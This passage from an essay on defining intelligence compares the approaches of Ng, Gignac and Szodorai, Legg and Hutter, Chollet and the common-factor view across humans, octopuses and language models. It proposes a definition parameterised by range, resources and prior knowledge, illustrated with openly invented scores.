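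The definition is too liberal because it doesn't require a system to produce anything new. Ng accepts systems that mostly memorise, and even treats a species that produces offspring as showing intelligence. A photocopier would fully satisfy the definition, since no judge could tell exact copies from the originals.

Measures also need some care to make them nest. A brilliant chess program scores high on chess but close to zero on an average over all subjects, so a general definition that demanded a high average would exclude it. The general definition should instead require only some success under some setting:

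x is intelligent if and only if C(x, s) > 0 for some setting s.

Here C is the measured capacity and s is the complete list of settings. Any narrower kind that fixes s and requires a positive score automatically falls under the general concept.

### Parallel definitions of human and artificial intelligence

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) gives matching definitions of human and artificial intelligence. Human intelligence is a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive processes, such as attention and vision. Artificial intelligence is an artificial system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through computational algorithms. The definitions include "maximal" because people don't always use the ability they have.

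Requiring novelty separates intelligence from expertise. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits, but one student whom Gignac and Szodorai mention reached 106 after roughly 600 hours of practice. Such gains rarely carry over to other tasks. In another study, training people to remember digits didn't help them remember letters.

The two definitions share the core *a system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals*. An octopus that learns to put out a lamp has this capacity, and so would an alien physicist. The core therefore works quite well as a general concept, and it contains no human trait. The conditions that each definition adds are less successful because the types of process they name may overlap. Many cognitive scientists think that brains compute, and a robot with a camera arguably perceives. The definitions therefore distinguish the two kinds of intelligence mainly by the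 words "human" and "artificial".

"Novel" also needs explaining. A thermostat set to 21.3 °C for the first time has a new goal, but reaching it takes no intelligence. The goal has to be new relative to what the system already has built in, which is the idea behind Chollet's generalisation difficulty. Gignac and Szodorai prefer "novel goals" to Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" because they find it more precise, but novelty and range are different. A program could solve one unfamiliar maze after another and be unable to do anything else.

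They reject adaptation as the core of intelligence because skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. But Wang's narrower sense of adaptation already excludes instinct and probably tanning. They also object that learning is only a small part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. That model lists human abilities, so the objection is weak against a definition meant for every species.

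For AGI, they use the common factor, defined as the variance that AI systems' scores on different tasks share. This definition again needs a population. They cite one study that looked for shared variation within individuals instead. It gave 101 people nine tests on 100 occasions, and people's good and bad days on different memory tests tended to coincide. Measuring variation within an individual could remove the need for a population, but the shared variation might only reflect sleep or mood, and a program that always performs the same would have no such variation to measure.

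By Gignac and Szodorai's own definition, the leading AI systems now have intelligence. In 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, with much less evidence of intelligence, because developers often train systems on the content of the tests. That worry was reasonable, but evidence from 2026 has made the conclusion outdated. Astra worked out the rules of games that came without instructions. The format of those games had been public for months, so OpenAI could have prepared the model for it. The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to explain by preparation, since there was no published solution to train on.

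### One definition for a human, an octopus and a language model

The shared core becomes more useful when we add three settings: the range of environments, the resources available and the system's prior knowledge. Intelligence is then the capacity to reach new goals across that range, with those resources and that knowledge. A goal is new if the system's prior knowledge doesn't already include a way to reach it. Specifying the settings defines narrower kinds of intelligence.

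| Setting | Human | Octopus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Trades, sciences, games and social life | Hunting, hiding, and getting into or out of things | Problems in text, images and code |
| Resources | Decades of learning, with tools and teachers | Usually less than five years, mostly alone | Computing power, and whatever memory the set-up preserves |
| Prior knowledge | Core Knowledge and, in adults, schooling | Instincts and what it has learned so far | Whatever training left in the network |
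| Example of a new goal | Learning contract law | Putting out a bright lamp | Winning a game without instructions |

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 no longer seem to conflict, because they come from different memory settings. The definition also excludes Block's conversation machine. Its tape counts as prior knowledge and covers every possible hour-long conversation, so no such conversation sets it a new goal. Ordinary thermostats and calculators fail for the same reason. A reasoning system also has built-in procedures, but it has to find a method before it can solve an unfamiliar problem, whereas a calculator's procedure leads straight to the answer.

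"General" then describes how wide a range a system can handle. Suppose we call a system competent in an environment if it reaches at least half of the new goals there. These scores are invented:

| Environment | Human | Octopus | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching crabs on a reef, without tools | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Escaping from containers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Contract law | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
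| Unfamiliar computer games | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Competent in** | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

The human has the broadest intelligence over this range. If we add three more reef tasks at which only the octopus is competent, the octopus does, even though none of them has become more or less capable. The octopus is then competent at five of the seven tasks, the human at three and the language model at two.

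### Who chooses the range

Whoever makes the comparison has to choose the range of tasks. Ng thinks concepts become prominent because they are useful in some environment, and that human needs are one such environment. This may explain why our tests contain more law than crab-catching, but it doesn't justify ignoring what an octopus needs. People also tend to choose tasks they can mark. Ng points out that judges can't reliably assess a performance whose details are too fine for them to distinguish, and Chollet had a similar reason for limiting his scope to human tasks.

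Weighting environments by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do, doesn't avoid the choice, since the weights depend on the reference machine. A more promising rule is to count tasks as one environment when learning one largely teaches the others. If a single hunting skill solves all four reef tasks, they count once, and the octopus loses its lead. The rule requires knowing how much tasks have in common, which nobody has measured for most tasks.

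The resources matter as much as the range. The human did badly on the reef because the setting ruled out tools. With a baited trap, which people can learn to build, the human would probably catch more crabs than the octopus. So anyone who says that people are more generally intelligent than octopuses should state both the range and the resources, preferably before seeing any results. The claim is likely to hold for most ranges that aren't mainly about life on a reef, and for nearly all of them if people may use what they can make.

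### The main definitions under the four conditions

The table shows whether each of the four approaches described earlier meets the nesting conditions. The first row treats human cognition as a general standard, not only as a standard for human-level AI. The row on skill learning leaves the scope of tasks open, as Chollet's formula allows.

| Definition by | Includes every kind | No species-specific trait | Excludes something | Yields narrower kinds |
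|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognition | No. An alien physicist without sight or hearing falls short. | No. It tests English, speech sounds and US history. | Yes. Thermostats and chess programs fail. | Only human-level kinds. Further conditions can't bring back the octopus. |
| Computable environments | Yes. Anything that acts gets a score. | Partly. The formula has none, but the reference machine can favour one species. | Hardly. Even an agent that does nothing scores above zero. | Yes. One can restrict the environments. |
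| Skill learning | Mostly. Any learner qualifies, but Wang excludes a good reasoner with fixed responses. | Yes, until someone sets the scope to human tasks. | Yes. Calculators and ordinary thermostats have nothing to learn. | Yes. One can set the scope and the prior knowledge. |
| Common factor | No. A lone alien or a set of identical machines has no factor. | Yes. The method works on mice and programs, though the tests may favour a species. | Yes, but not reliably narrow systems. Chess programs can share a strong factor. | No. Another population may have a factor with an unrelated cause. |
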